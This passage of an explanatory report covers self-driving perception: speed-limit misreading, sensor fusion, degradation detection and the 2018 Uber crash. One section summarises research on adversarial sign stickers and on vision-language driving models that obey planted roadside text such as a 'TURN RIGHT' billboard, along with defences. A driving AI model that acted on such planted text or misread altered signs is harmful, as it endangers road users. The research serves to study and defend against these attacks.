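The test was short, and an advocacy group ran it. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) notes that Tesla had published a study finding that cars using FSD do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. Both findings could be true, since much of the traffic in a 30 zone may also be driving at 44. The Flemish transport ministry, which approved FSD in Belgium, replied that the driver "remains 100% responsible". That is correct for driver assistance, but the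 driver is a weaker safeguard when the car's screen shows the wrong limit.

Speed limits that depend on the time of day seem especially difficult. *We took a self‑driving car on the road for 100 days* (Zheng, 2026) describes daily driving with FSD in Queensland, Australia, where the researchers had to intervene more than 90 per cent of the time at school zones and other time-restricted limits. Once, the car obeyed a school-zone limit in the evening, hours after it had ended. Zheng does not say how many such zones the researchers drove through, so the percentage is hard to compare with Thatcham's. One cheap remedy proposed is for road authorities to repeat signs more often, which would give a car more chances to correct a misreading.

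### Signs that someone has altered

People can also alter a sign so that drivers still read it correctly but software does not. In 2018, Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a real stop sign could keep a neural network from detecting it. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee made a small change to a 35 mph sign, and the camera systems in two 2016 Teslas read it as 85. One car, whose cruise control used the reading, began to accelerate towards 85 before the driver braked. A newer version of the camera did not make the mistake, though McAfee tested it less extensively.

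Most later studies attacked research models on a computer, so they did not show whether the methods worked on cars people could buy. Wang, Xie and colleagues (*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, 2024) tested four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The four came from a list of five (a Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the researchers did not say which one they left out or which car gave which result. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both.

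The team reproduced three published methods for hiding signs, including Eykholt's. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the altered signs using two publicly available networks and hoped the effect would carry over. Five sign-reading functions, three methods and two networks made 30 combinations, and the team tested each one three times. The cars drove towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

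Two of the 30 combinations worked on all three runs, and the rest never worked. Both successes involved stop signs and the same car, the one that could read both types of sign. That car still read every altered speed-limit sign correctly. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks. One of the successes used Eykholt's method, which had worked only 18.9 per cent of the time in those tests. The method with the highest original success rate, 89.8 per cent, failed on every car.

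These results are reassuring about the risk of a single sticker that fools every car, but much less so about the risk to any particular car. Each combination was also run only three times, and a method that fools a car half the time would have a one-in-eight chance of failing all three runs.

The low speed probably helped the cars too. A car that starts 50 metres from a sign has about 22 seconds to recognise it at 5 mph, but under 4 seconds at 30 mph.

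### How memory changes the odds

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars' memory of signs was a major reason for the low success rate. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars responded on every run as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for less than three seconds, so these cars must have stored the sign with its location.

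Memory helps because a car that remembers the signs it detects will miss a hidden sign only if the sign stays hidden throughout the approach. Suppose the sign has a 0.9 probability of being hidden in each frame, and the car stores it after a single detection. If the frames are independent, the chance that the sign stays hidden for a 20-frame approach is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The same arithmetic applies when glare or a branch makes a sign hard to see.

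Successive camera frames are not independent. At 20 frames per second, a car at 50 km/h moves only 14 metres in 20 frames, so nearly every image shows the same branch, faded paint or sticker from nearly the same angle. If each frame has a 0.9 probability of hiding the sign and the frames are independent, the probability that all 20 hide it is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. If the frames fall into four groups that succeed or fail together, it rises to 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. In the extreme case, nine signs in ten are undetectable in every frame and the tenth is visible in every frame. The probability of missing a sign over the whole approach is then 0.9, the same as for a single frame, and remembering earlier frames does not help.

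Wang and colleagues' model handles this by dividing the approach into segments just long enough for the car to store a sign. If a car can normally detect the sign from *d* metres away, travels at *v* metres per second and needs *t* seconds to store it, there are *m* = *d*/(*vt*) segments. Let *f*ⱼ be the chance that the alteration works in segment *j*. Then

P(real sign stays hidden) = *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ

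P(fake sign is stored) = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ)

If a vehicle remembers every sign it detects, hiding a real sign from it becomes harder, but planting a fake one becomes far easier. Suppose an attack has a 50 per cent chance of working in each of five segments. Hiding a sign succeeds 3 per cent of the time because it must work in every segment, while planting one succeeds 97 per cent of the time because it only has to work in one.

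The result depends heavily on *t*, which the tests showed only to be at most one second. If an attack has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each segment of *t* seconds, its chance of hiding the sign throughout a 30-metre approach at 30 mph is about 1 per cent if *t* is 0.05 seconds and 79 per cent if it is one second. Wang and colleagues averaged over this range and several speeds. For attackers who know the network, the estimated success of Eykholt's method fell from 56.8 per cent without memory to 6.6 per cent with it, and that of the most effective of the three methods fell from 87.1 to 45.1 per cent.

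Eykholt's method did badly because it worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres but only 10 per cent of the time between 5 and 10 metres, where the car would usually recognise the sign. The model counts that as a failed attack. However, a car travelling at 30 mph that first recognises a stop sign from 10 metres away has almost no room to stop. The model therefore overstates how much memory protects the car in the case of stop signs.

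It is also uncertain how far memory explains the results on real cars. The altered signs fooled only one car, which had a memory, and never fooled the only car without one. The alterations may have failed on the other cars simply because those cars' networks differed too much from the public ones. Wang and colleagues call memory a "potential major factor", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

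Storing sign readings can also prolong an accidental error. If a car stores the 80 on a lorry's sticker as the speed limit and the next speed-limit sign is 2 kilometres away, it may keep the wrong limit for more than two minutes at 50 km/h.

Developers can require several matching detections before the car stores a sign, which reduces false signs but makes the car miss more real ones. If each frame has a 1 per cent chance of producing a false sign, then over 20 independent frames, a car that needs one detection will store a false sign 18 per cent of the time, and a car that needs three will do so about 0.1 per cent of the time. But the car that needs three will also miss the hard-to-see sign in the earlier example 68 per cent of the time, instead of 12 per cent. The requirement helps less when errors are correlated across frames, since a sticker that looks like a speed limit in one frame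 will probably look like one in the next two.

### When a driving model takes text as an instruction

Conventional sign recognition sorts signs into a fixed set of categories, so a billboard with the words "turn right" usually has no effect on it. Some researchers now build driving systems around vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text together and can describe a scene or propose a plan in words. These models can understand an unusual sign that fits none of the fixed categories, but they can also read the billboard and may follow its instruction.

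*CHAI* (2025), by Luis Burbano and colleagues, studied this as a security problem. The team placed misleading written instructions in the surroundings of four systems based on such models: a driving system, two drone applications and a real robotic vehicle. They showed that the text could change what the systems did. According to The Drive, the tests used simulations and a miniature car, so they do not show that the attack would work on a production car.

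*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) tested a less contrived case, using edited photographs of real streets. A model with six camera views received the command "Drive ahead" while a roadside billboard showed "TURN RIGHT" and an arrow. An advertiser could put up such a billboard without intending to attack a car. Text may also do harm without changing the car's plan. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in the scene that makes a model reason for longer. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 metres during each extra second of reasoning.

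Stopping a model from reading text can protect it from misleading words, but this doesn't suit a car that has to obey signs such as "Road closed". *Dyslexify* (2025) takes roughly this approach with CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, by switching off the internal components that pass written words on to its output. Accuracy rose by up to 22 per cent on images with misleading text and fell by less than 1 per cent on ordinary images. The method is meant for uses in which the risk of manipulation outweighs the benefit of reading.

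*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) keeps the model's ability to read. The method finds the text most likely to affect the answer, replaces it with two different irrelevant phrases, and checks whether the model gives the same answer both times. The paper reports that, on general image benchmarks, the method repaired roughly 68 to 75 per cent of misled answers and spoiled about 1 per cent of good ones. The harm could be much greater on the road, because replacing the words on a genuine detour sign removes information the car needs.

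Comparing the text with the rest of the scene suits driving better. In a drone test in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, someone had added the words "Safe to land" to a rooftop with people on it, and an unprotected model chose that roof. The proposed defence detected the conflict between the text and the people, and chose another roof. This works when something visible conflicts with the words, but on an empty street the camera sees nothing that contradicts a false "Road closed" sign. The car would need another source, such as a current list of road closures, and a genuine emergency closure may not be on that list yet.

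## Combining sensors and detecting that they have degraded

When fog hides a pedestrian from a car's camera, the car's radar can still detect the pedestrian. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors. A second sensor can fill gaps in the first one's data, and a conflict between the two can reveal that one has degraded. How much the second sensor helps depends on how the software combines the data and how often both sensors fail for the same reason.

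### Where the data come together

In early fusion, the software joins the raw measurements before it looks for objects. It might project each lidar point into the camera image and attach the colour of the pixel where the point lands. One network then searches the joined data, so faint evidence from both sensors can add up. But the sensors have to stay precisely aligned. If a knock turns the lidar by half a degree, its points shift sideways by half a metre at 60 metres, and a pedestrian's points take on the colour of the wall behind.

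In late fusion, each sensor's detection software produces its own list of objects, and a final step merges the lists. If one sensor fails, the other's list is still usable, but each list leaves out weak evidence before the merge. Suppose a pedestrian stands at a certain spot 1 per cent of the time, and the camera data alone would raise that probability to 40 per cent, as would the lidar data alone. If each list includes only objects above 50 per cent, the merged list omits the pedestrian. Yet if the two sensors err independently, their combined evidence makes the probability about 98 per cent.

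Intermediate fusion merges the data partway through the network. Separate layers first turn each sensor's data into features, which are arrays of numbers that describe patterns such as edges and surfaces. The software places the features on a shared grid, often a bird's-eye view of the road, and further layers find the objects. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a production example, a "Sensor Fusion Encoder" that combines camera, lidar and radar inputs over time.

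### Giving each sensor the right weight

Suppose two sensors estimate the distance to the same object as *x*₁ and *x*₂, with typical errors *σ*₁ and *σ*₂. If the errors are independent and average out to zero, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by 1/*σ*²:

*x* = (*x*₁/*σ*₁² + *x*₂/*σ*₂²) / (1/*σ*₁² + 1/*σ*₂²)

If the lidar's typical error in clear air is half a metre and the camera's is 6 metres, the lidar gets 99 per cent of the weight in the combined estimate. Suppose a van is 60 metres ahead in fog, and the camera estimates 58 metres while the lidar reports an echo from the fog at 20 metres. With the clear-air weights, the combined estimate is about 20 metres, and the car may brake hard unnecessarily. If the software raises the lidar's typical error to 30 metres, the same measurements give a combined estimate of about 57 metres. Such incorrect weights could explain why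 lidar plus a camera did worse than a camera alone in the fog-chamber tests by Walz and colleagues.

Mud on a lens ruins only part of the image, so a single weight for each sensor is too crude. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion*, trained a network to estimate reliability separately for each small cell of the camera and lidar data. They added 13 kinds of artificial damage to simulated data, including mud, flare and a blocked wedge of the lidar's view, and recorded the location and severity of the damage. The network multiplies each cell's features by exp(−*ηV*), where *V* is the cell's estimated unreliability and *η* is a learned constant. It also adjusts the overall weights of the camera and the lidar, but keeps each at 15 per cent or more, because a badly damaged image may still contain a readable traffic light.

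The team tested it on 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator, with the damage lasting the whole route. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, so a perfect score is 100.

| Method | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
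| Both, weighted by content | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, weighted by estimated reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

With equal weights, adding a healthy sensor to a damaged one brought no benefit, since the small differences between the top two rows are within the variation between runs. Weighting the sensors by reliability improved the scores considerably, but the best were still below 50, and the test favoured this method by using the same kinds of damage as the training.

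When both sensors were damaged, the network cut the lidar's weight sharply as the damage grew worse and gave the damaged camera more weight. Relative weights can only show which of two sensors is better, so a car also needs an absolute measure of whether the better one is good enough. Tao and colleagues' network produces one, an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which a safety controller could use.

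*Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) reports a similar pattern in software that labels every point in a 3D scene. Sensor failures and calibration drift cut the scores of leading fusion methods by 5 to 16 percentage points, and adding a corrupted second sensor could make the software perform worse than it did with one good sensor. A version that estimated each sensor's reliability lost 1.2 points when sensors failed, compared with about 5 for a strong competing method.

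### When a sensor disappears

A missing sensor should be easier to handle than a corrupted one because the software can tell that the data have stopped, but it still has to work without them. In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) removed either the camera or the lidar data from recordings of real driving in Boston and Singapore. The table gives each method's mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the software finds more of the real objects and reports fewer false ones.

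| Method | Both sensors | Lidar only | Cameras only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 0.669 | 0.564 | 0.011 |
| UniBEV | 0.642 | 0.582 | 0.350 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 0.674 | 0.645 | 0.200 |

BEVFusion, a widely used intermediate-fusion method, detected almost nothing with six working cameras and no lidar. Other software can detect objects from the same images, so the problem was that the network had learned to depend on the lidar. SB-BEVFusion did better because it was trained on every scene with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only. *MambaFusion* (2026) used a related technique, dropping sensors at random during training, and kept 85 per cent of its precision without cameras and 67 per cent without lidar. A car with two kinds of sensor therefore has a backup only if its developer has trained and tested the software on each kind alone.

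Losing a sensor can also degrade one measurement and leave the others intact. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) analysed 315 seconds in which one racing car chased another at high speed. Estimates of the other car's speed became much less accurate without radar, as did estimates of its position without lidar. The cameras mainly helped track the other car beyond the lidar's range.

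These experiments damage or remove one sensor and leave the other in perfect condition, but bad weather seldom affects only one sensor. In the weather tests of *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026), simulated fog, rain, snow and sunlight all disturb both the camera and the lidar, and only night affects the camera alone.

### Why redundancy is worth less than it looks

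Suppose two channels, each with its own sensor and software, each fail once in 1,000 hours on average. If the failures are independent, both channels will fail in the same hour about once in a million hours (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, these shared failures alone will occur about 50 times in a million hours.

Safety engineers call the shared fraction *β*. If *p* is each channel's chance of failing in an hour, then

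P(both fail) ≈ *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

*Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes this as the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in many industries. It puts *β* at roughly 1 to 10 per cent for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where the components share an environment, a design or maintenance. It treats 20 per cent as typical of poorly separated components and 50 per cent as a stress case. For the two channels above, the results are:

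| Shared fraction *β* | Both fail in the same hour |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third channel hardly reduces the rate at which all channels fail together. Three independent channels would do so once in a billion hours, but if *β* is 5 per cent, a shared cause still disables all three 5 times in 100,000 hours.

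The sensors on a car share an environment, so spray from one lorry can cover a camera's windscreen and a lidar's window at the same time. The sensors may also share a power supply or a bracket that a minor collision bends, and they often share a processor. ServeTheHome (2026) describes a Waymo chip that takes in every sensor stream in the car. If such a chip stops, working sensors are useless unless a second computer can take over.

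Gaps in training data are a less visible cause of shared failure. If neither the camera network nor the lidar network has ever trained on an overturned lorry, both may fail to recognise one. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often separately built networks go wrong on the same input. Even for their most diverse networks, which had different designs and training data, the correlation between errors was about 0.6. If two channels that each fail with probability *p* have correlation *ρ*, they fail together with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and *ρ* at 0.6, that is about 6 in 10,000, or 600 times the probability if the failures were independent. The experiments used small pictures of digits, letters and everyday objects, so driving networks may behave differently. Giving the networks different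 simulated sensors reduced the correlation more than the other measures did, but the errors were still far from independent.

Separately written versions of ordinary software can also fail together. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes 24 such versions of a program that did so significantly more often than expected by chance. Writers who work from the same ambiguous specification tend to misread it in the same places.

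Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, has made the best-known argument that camera and lidar errors can be independent. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) acknowledges that fog and rain affect both sensors, but argues that the errors differ because cameras miss real objects while lidar detects objects that aren't there. However, lidar also misses real objects in fog. In Ritter's test, neither the lidar nor the camera detected the pedestrians.

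Mobileye's later design separates the sensors more. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that merging all the sensors into one picture provides redundancy but not independence. It proposes two complete channels, one with only cameras and one with radar and lidar, each able to drive the car alone. This removes shared fusion software as a common cause of failure, but fog can still affect both channels at once.

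Designers must also decide what the car does when its sensor channels disagree. Suppose it has two channels whose errors are independent, and each misses 1 per cent of real obstacles and reports a false one on 0.1 per cent of clear stretches. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses only 0.01 per cent of obstacles but brakes falsely nearly twice as often as it would with one channel. If it brakes only when both channels report one, it almost never brakes falsely but misses about 2 per cent of obstacles.

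### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla avoids this choice by using only cameras. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists 8 to 11 cameras and no lidar for Tesla, compared with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars for Waymo's latest system. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 (Electrek, 2025). In August 2025 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "Lidar and radar reduce safety due to sensor contention" and asked which sensor wins if they disagree.

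The question is fair because equal weighting did badly in Tao and colleagues' tests, and radar that cannot distinguish a stopped lorry from an overhead gantry forces a choice between missed obstacles and false braking. Additional sensors also cost money, an objection Musk had raised earlier, in 2019, when he called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" (Fortune, 2025).

But contention arises from how software combines the data, and weighting each sensor by its reliability reduces it. Nor is it limited to lidar and radar. *RAF* (2026) found that adding a camera to software that already combined lidar and radar helped little in bad weather and sometimes made the results worse. By Musk's reasoning, that would be a reason to remove the camera. A car with only cameras still makes the errors that another sensor would have contradicted, but it has no conflicting measurement to reveal them.

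Waymo makes the opposite case in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which calls multiple kinds of sensor "indispensable". Lidar measures shape, cameras read signs and traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain, fog or dust. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports that the company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told a 2026 event that the sensors are "not backups to each other". He meant that each contributes something the others lack, and that with "weak sensing" safety improves quickly at first but levels off too early. Sometimes the sensors do serve as backups, though. TechRadar reports Dolgov's example of a Waymo car that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in the wipers and covered a camera.

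Most of Waymo's evidence for the levelling-off is unpublished. *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) reports the company's claim that visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than when it removed one or more in training, but *10 AI Lessons* gives no figures for the comparison. Waymo also has a commercial interest in a standard that its rivals do not meet. Axios concluded that the company's experience gives its argument weight but does not settle the debate.

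Some evidence supports using cameras alone. *MOJITO* (2026) reports that a planning network still scored 86.8 out of 100 on a benchmark with only camera images. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) judges that Tesla's system performed robustly within a defined area of Austin, on hardware cheap enough for ordinary production cars. That assessment covers supervised driving, which even Dolgov regards as a reasonable use for cameras alone. If fog blocks the camera's view, a supervised car needs to warn its driver, but a driverless car has to stop safely using whatever sensing remains. It therefore needs a sensor that fog does not degrade in the same way.

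Crash statistics can't yet settle the question. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Fortune that companies do not publish comparable safety figures. The US investigation of Tesla's driver assistance may produce other evidence. In its letter to the company, NHTSA (2026) asks for all material related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the regulator considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of vision-only sensing. The document's contents are not public, though its title is suggestive.

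### Ways to notice degraded sensing

Sensor fusion can compensate for a failure but also hide it. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* points out that a system that shifts weight away from a bad sensor may not identify which sensor is bad or why. A car could drive for weeks on its lidar while its camera slowly clouded over, and nobody would know that it had lost its backup. The vehicle therefore needs a separate function to detect degradation.

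The simplest checks examine the signal itself. Software can verify that frames arrive on time, that an image isn't mostly white or black, and that the radar still receives echoes from the road. It can also look for blockages. When a car moves, nearly everything in the image moves too, so a patch that stays the same for several seconds is probably dirt. These checks catch dead sensors and mud quite well, but they don't detect a sensor whose output looks normal but is wrong. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults* lists several such faults, including vibration that shifts one sensor relative to another, late timestamps, and a filter inside the sensor that discards real detections.

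An image-quality classifier is a network trained on images labelled as foggy, dazzled, dirty or clear, which then scores each new image. Tesla's degradation detector uses classifiers of roughly this kind. A classifier can easily miss a problem that was rare in its training images, and most datasets of degraded sensing concentrate on weather. It also scores only the quality of the image, not whether the driving software interprets it correctly. A sharp, well-lit image of a faded 30 speed-limit sign should score as clear, even if the software misreads the sign.

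The driving software can estimate its own uncertainty. In one common method, the network produces an uncertainty *V* with each answer, and training penalises it by *ℓ*/*V* + log *V*, where *ℓ* measures how wrong the answer was. For a given error this penalty is smallest when *V* = *ℓ*, so the network learns to predict the size of its errors, but only from errors in its training data. In Tao and colleagues' tests, complete loss of the camera image raised the estimated unreliability to 37 times its normal level, but a shift in colour raised it to only 1.1 times. They could not tell whether the shift was harmless or the network had failed to detect a real problem.

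Another method is to run several detectors on the same image and measure how much their outputs differ. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that the performance of such an ensemble fell consistently as fog thickened, which makes the ensemble a plausible warning signal. But networks with correlated errors can agree on a wrong answer, and measuring their disagreement would then miss the failure.

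Unfamiliar-input detection instead checks whether the current scene resembles the training data. The software compares the network's features for the new image with those recorded in training, and raises an alarm if the distance between them is large. This can catch smoke or an odd reflection that no classifier has a label for, but it can also trigger an alarm for an unusual object seen in perfect visibility, such as a carnival float. It can miss degradation that leaves the scene looking familiar, as when fog hides a pedestrian and the camera shows what appears to be an ordinary empty road.

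A second kind of sensor provides a check on the camera. If the lidar measures a solid object 30 metres ahead and the camera software reports an open road, at least one of them is wrong. With only two sensors, the software may not be able to tell which. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults* describes earlier work that used radar as a trusted reference for finding faults in the camera and lidar, which works as long as the radar is working properly. Comparing sensors doesn't help when both miss the same object, or when only one can measure the thing in question. For example, neither lidar nor radar can show that a camera has mistaken a red light for green.

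The car can also check its sensors against its map. If the map shows lamp posts and signs up to 100 metres ahead and the car detects only those within 40, its real sensing range is probably about 40 metres. This test is attractive because it measures performance directly, but the landmarks have to be as hard to detect as the hazards. Kim and colleagues found that reflective road signs stay visible to lidar in rain and fog, so a car that used them for this check could greatly overestimate how far away it would detect a pedestrian. The map also can't reveal a missed pedestrian, because pedestrians are not on it.

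The hardest case for all these methods is a confident error. Suppose a branch covers part of an 80 sign and the software reads it as 30, or the software reads a worn 30 as 80. The camera is clean and the image is sharp. The network's confidence is high because the visible strokes look like the wrong digit and a speed-limit sign is a familiar object. Lidar detects a flat panel on a post, which fits either reading. The car has almost no chance of detecting the error without a map that has the correct limit, and even with one, it would have to decide whether the map was out of date.

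### Why most alarms can be false

A detector produces a score, and its developer has to choose the threshold at which the score triggers an alarm. Suppose sensing is degraded 1 per cent of the time. The detector catches 95 per cent of degraded minutes and wrongly raises an alarm in 2 per cent of normal ones. Out of 10,000 minutes of driving:

- 100 are degraded, and the detector raises an alarm in 95 of them.
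- 9,900 are normal, and it raises an alarm in 198 of them.

Of the 293 alarms, 95 are correct, or about a third. The detector is quite accurate by most standards, but normal minutes outnumber degraded ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. A driver would get an alarm about every 34 minutes.

Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more degraded minutes. If it cut false alarms to 0.2 per cent of normal minutes and detection to 70 per cent, about 78 per cent of alarms would be right, but the car would miss 30 degraded minutes instead of 5. A developer who looks only at complaints about needless warnings would see this as an improvement. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its detectors' thresholds and their counts of true and false alarms, which would reveal such a trade-off.

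A better way to reduce false alarms is to adjust the starting probability using local weather reports. In an area where sensing is degraded 10 per cent of the time, 84 per cent of the original detector's alarms are correct. The vehicle can also match its response to the strength of the evidence. If failing to slow down in degraded conditions does 50 times as much harm as slowing down needlessly, the vehicle should slow down whenever the probability of degradation exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. An alarm that is right a third of the time easily justifies easing off the accelerator, though perhaps not an emergency stop on a motorway.

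### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit faced the same trade-off in deciding when its test cars should brake hard. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a developmental ADS, supervised by a human operator. The road was dry and had street lighting, and the system reported no sensor faults. According to the NTSB, the system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

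| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

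Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore kept processing the woman as a new object and did not predict from her movement that she was crossing the road. The sensors were supplying enough data to show that something was moving towards the car's lane. The repeated changes in classification were also a sign of unreliable perception, but the system did not slow the car in response to them.

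The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. It had programmed the car to suppress braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The car did not alert the operator when the second began. When it ended, the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

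The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the delay's effect. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 43 mph. Braking at once within the system's own limits would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because the system restricted how quickly braking could build up. The police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the full force had applied instantly. Because brakes take a moment to reach full force, the car would probably still have hit the pedestrian, but at a much lower speed. Had the software recognised the hazard at 2.5 seconds before impact, steady braking at 4.2 m/s² would have stopped the car short of her. The earlier errors therefore mattered more than the second of suppressed braking, but that second removed most of the car's remaining chance to make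 the crash less severe.

The suppression was justified only if the operator was watching the road, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB identified her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision-avoidance functions during testing. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as the system's limits allow even when braking can only make the collision less severe.

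## What the vehicle does when it can no longer see well enough

A car that detects degraded sensing has several options between carrying on as normal and stopping at once. The table lists them from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What the car needs to know | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the sensor | Which sensor is dirty | Washing can briefly block the view |
| Slow down | How far away it can detect hazards, and how well the tyres grip | Faster traffic closes in from behind |
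| Lengthen the gap ahead | Distance and speed of the vehicle in front | Other drivers cut in |
| Restrict manoeuvres, such as overtaking | Which directions the sensors still cover | Hesitation confuses other drivers |
| Reroute | Where conditions are better | A longer trip on degraded sensors |
| Leave the operating domain, ending automated driving at the next suitable place | Its position and the nearest such place | More driving before it gets there |
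| Pull over | A free space, the lane edge, and traffic beside and behind | Crossing a lane or cycle path that it perceives poorly |
| Stop in the lane | The lane just ahead | Rear-end crashes and blocked traffic |

Pulling over requires more information than most milder responses, yet a car usually resorts to it when its sensing is at its worst. If the car delays, it may lose the ability to check the lane beside it and then can only stop in its own lane. A driver-assistance system can slow the car and lengthen the gap to the vehicle ahead, but it mostly relies on the driver to decide where to go and where to stop.

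Cleaning is the only response that restores the sensor, but it works only on dirt and water. Waymo (2026) has built cleaning systems into the cameras of its sixth-generation cars.

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, published a scale of this kind in a filing to California regulators (Cruise, 2024). It ranked five "degraded states" by how well the car could still drive. In the mildest state, the car finished its shift. In the second, it completed its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. In the third, it pulled over to the side of the road. In the fourth, a backup system slowed the car gradually and steered it clear of places such as intersections. In the fifth, the car stopped quickly in its lane. Cruise defined these states by recorded failures, so fog in front of a working camera would not necessarily trigger any of them. A car needs a separate rule for when every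 part works but the sensing range has shrunk.

### The speed that sight distance allows

The simplest such rule is that a car must be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect a hazard. Suppose it travels at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes at a steady rate *a*. It covers *vt* before braking and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking, so with a detection distance *d*, it needs

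*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *d*

Solving for the speed gives

*v* ≤ √(*a*²*t*² + 2*ad*) − *at*

The table applies this rule to a car that can detect hazards 30 metres ahead. The reaction time is half a second except where stated.

| Situation | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| Dry road, braking at 5 m/s² | 15 m/s (54 km/h) |
| Same, but one second to react | 13 m/s (47 km/h) |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 12 m/s (43 km/h) |
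| Ice, braking at 1 m/s² | 7.3 m/s (26 km/h) |
| Dry road, cyclist approaching head-on at 5 m/s | 10.7 m/s (39 km/h) |
| Dry road, identical car approaching in the same lane | 10 m/s (36 km/h) |

A moving hazard tightens the limit because it uses up part of the 30 metres. The cyclist covers about 13 metres while the car reacts and brakes, which leaves the car only 17 metres in which to stop. If two identical cars meet on a single-track road, each has to stop within 15 metres.

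The right value of *d* is the distance at which the car can detect the least visible hazard, not a reflective sign. If the car can detect a sign at 100 metres in the same fog, using that distance would allow a speed of 105 km/h on a dry road.

The formula also shows why a car should slow down early. A car that can detect hazards at 60 metres may travel at 22 m/s on a dry road. If its detection range suddenly halves and a stationary car appears 30 metres ahead, it will hit that car at about 17 m/s, or 62 km/h.

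Road designers use a similar calculation for human drivers. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) gives the US assumptions as a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and braking at 3.4 m/s². At 60 km/h, the stopping distance is then about 83 metres, and the usual design value is 85. An autonomous vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes equally hard needs 49 metres. It could therefore drive safely at 60 km/h in some fog where a person could not, if its sensors detect the hazard at least as far away as a person would.

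### Following another car in fog

Following distance has its own formula, because the car ahead also needs room to stop. *VLM-CASE* (2026) proposes one that takes account of grip and visibility. If we leave out any acceleration during the reaction time, the minimum gap is

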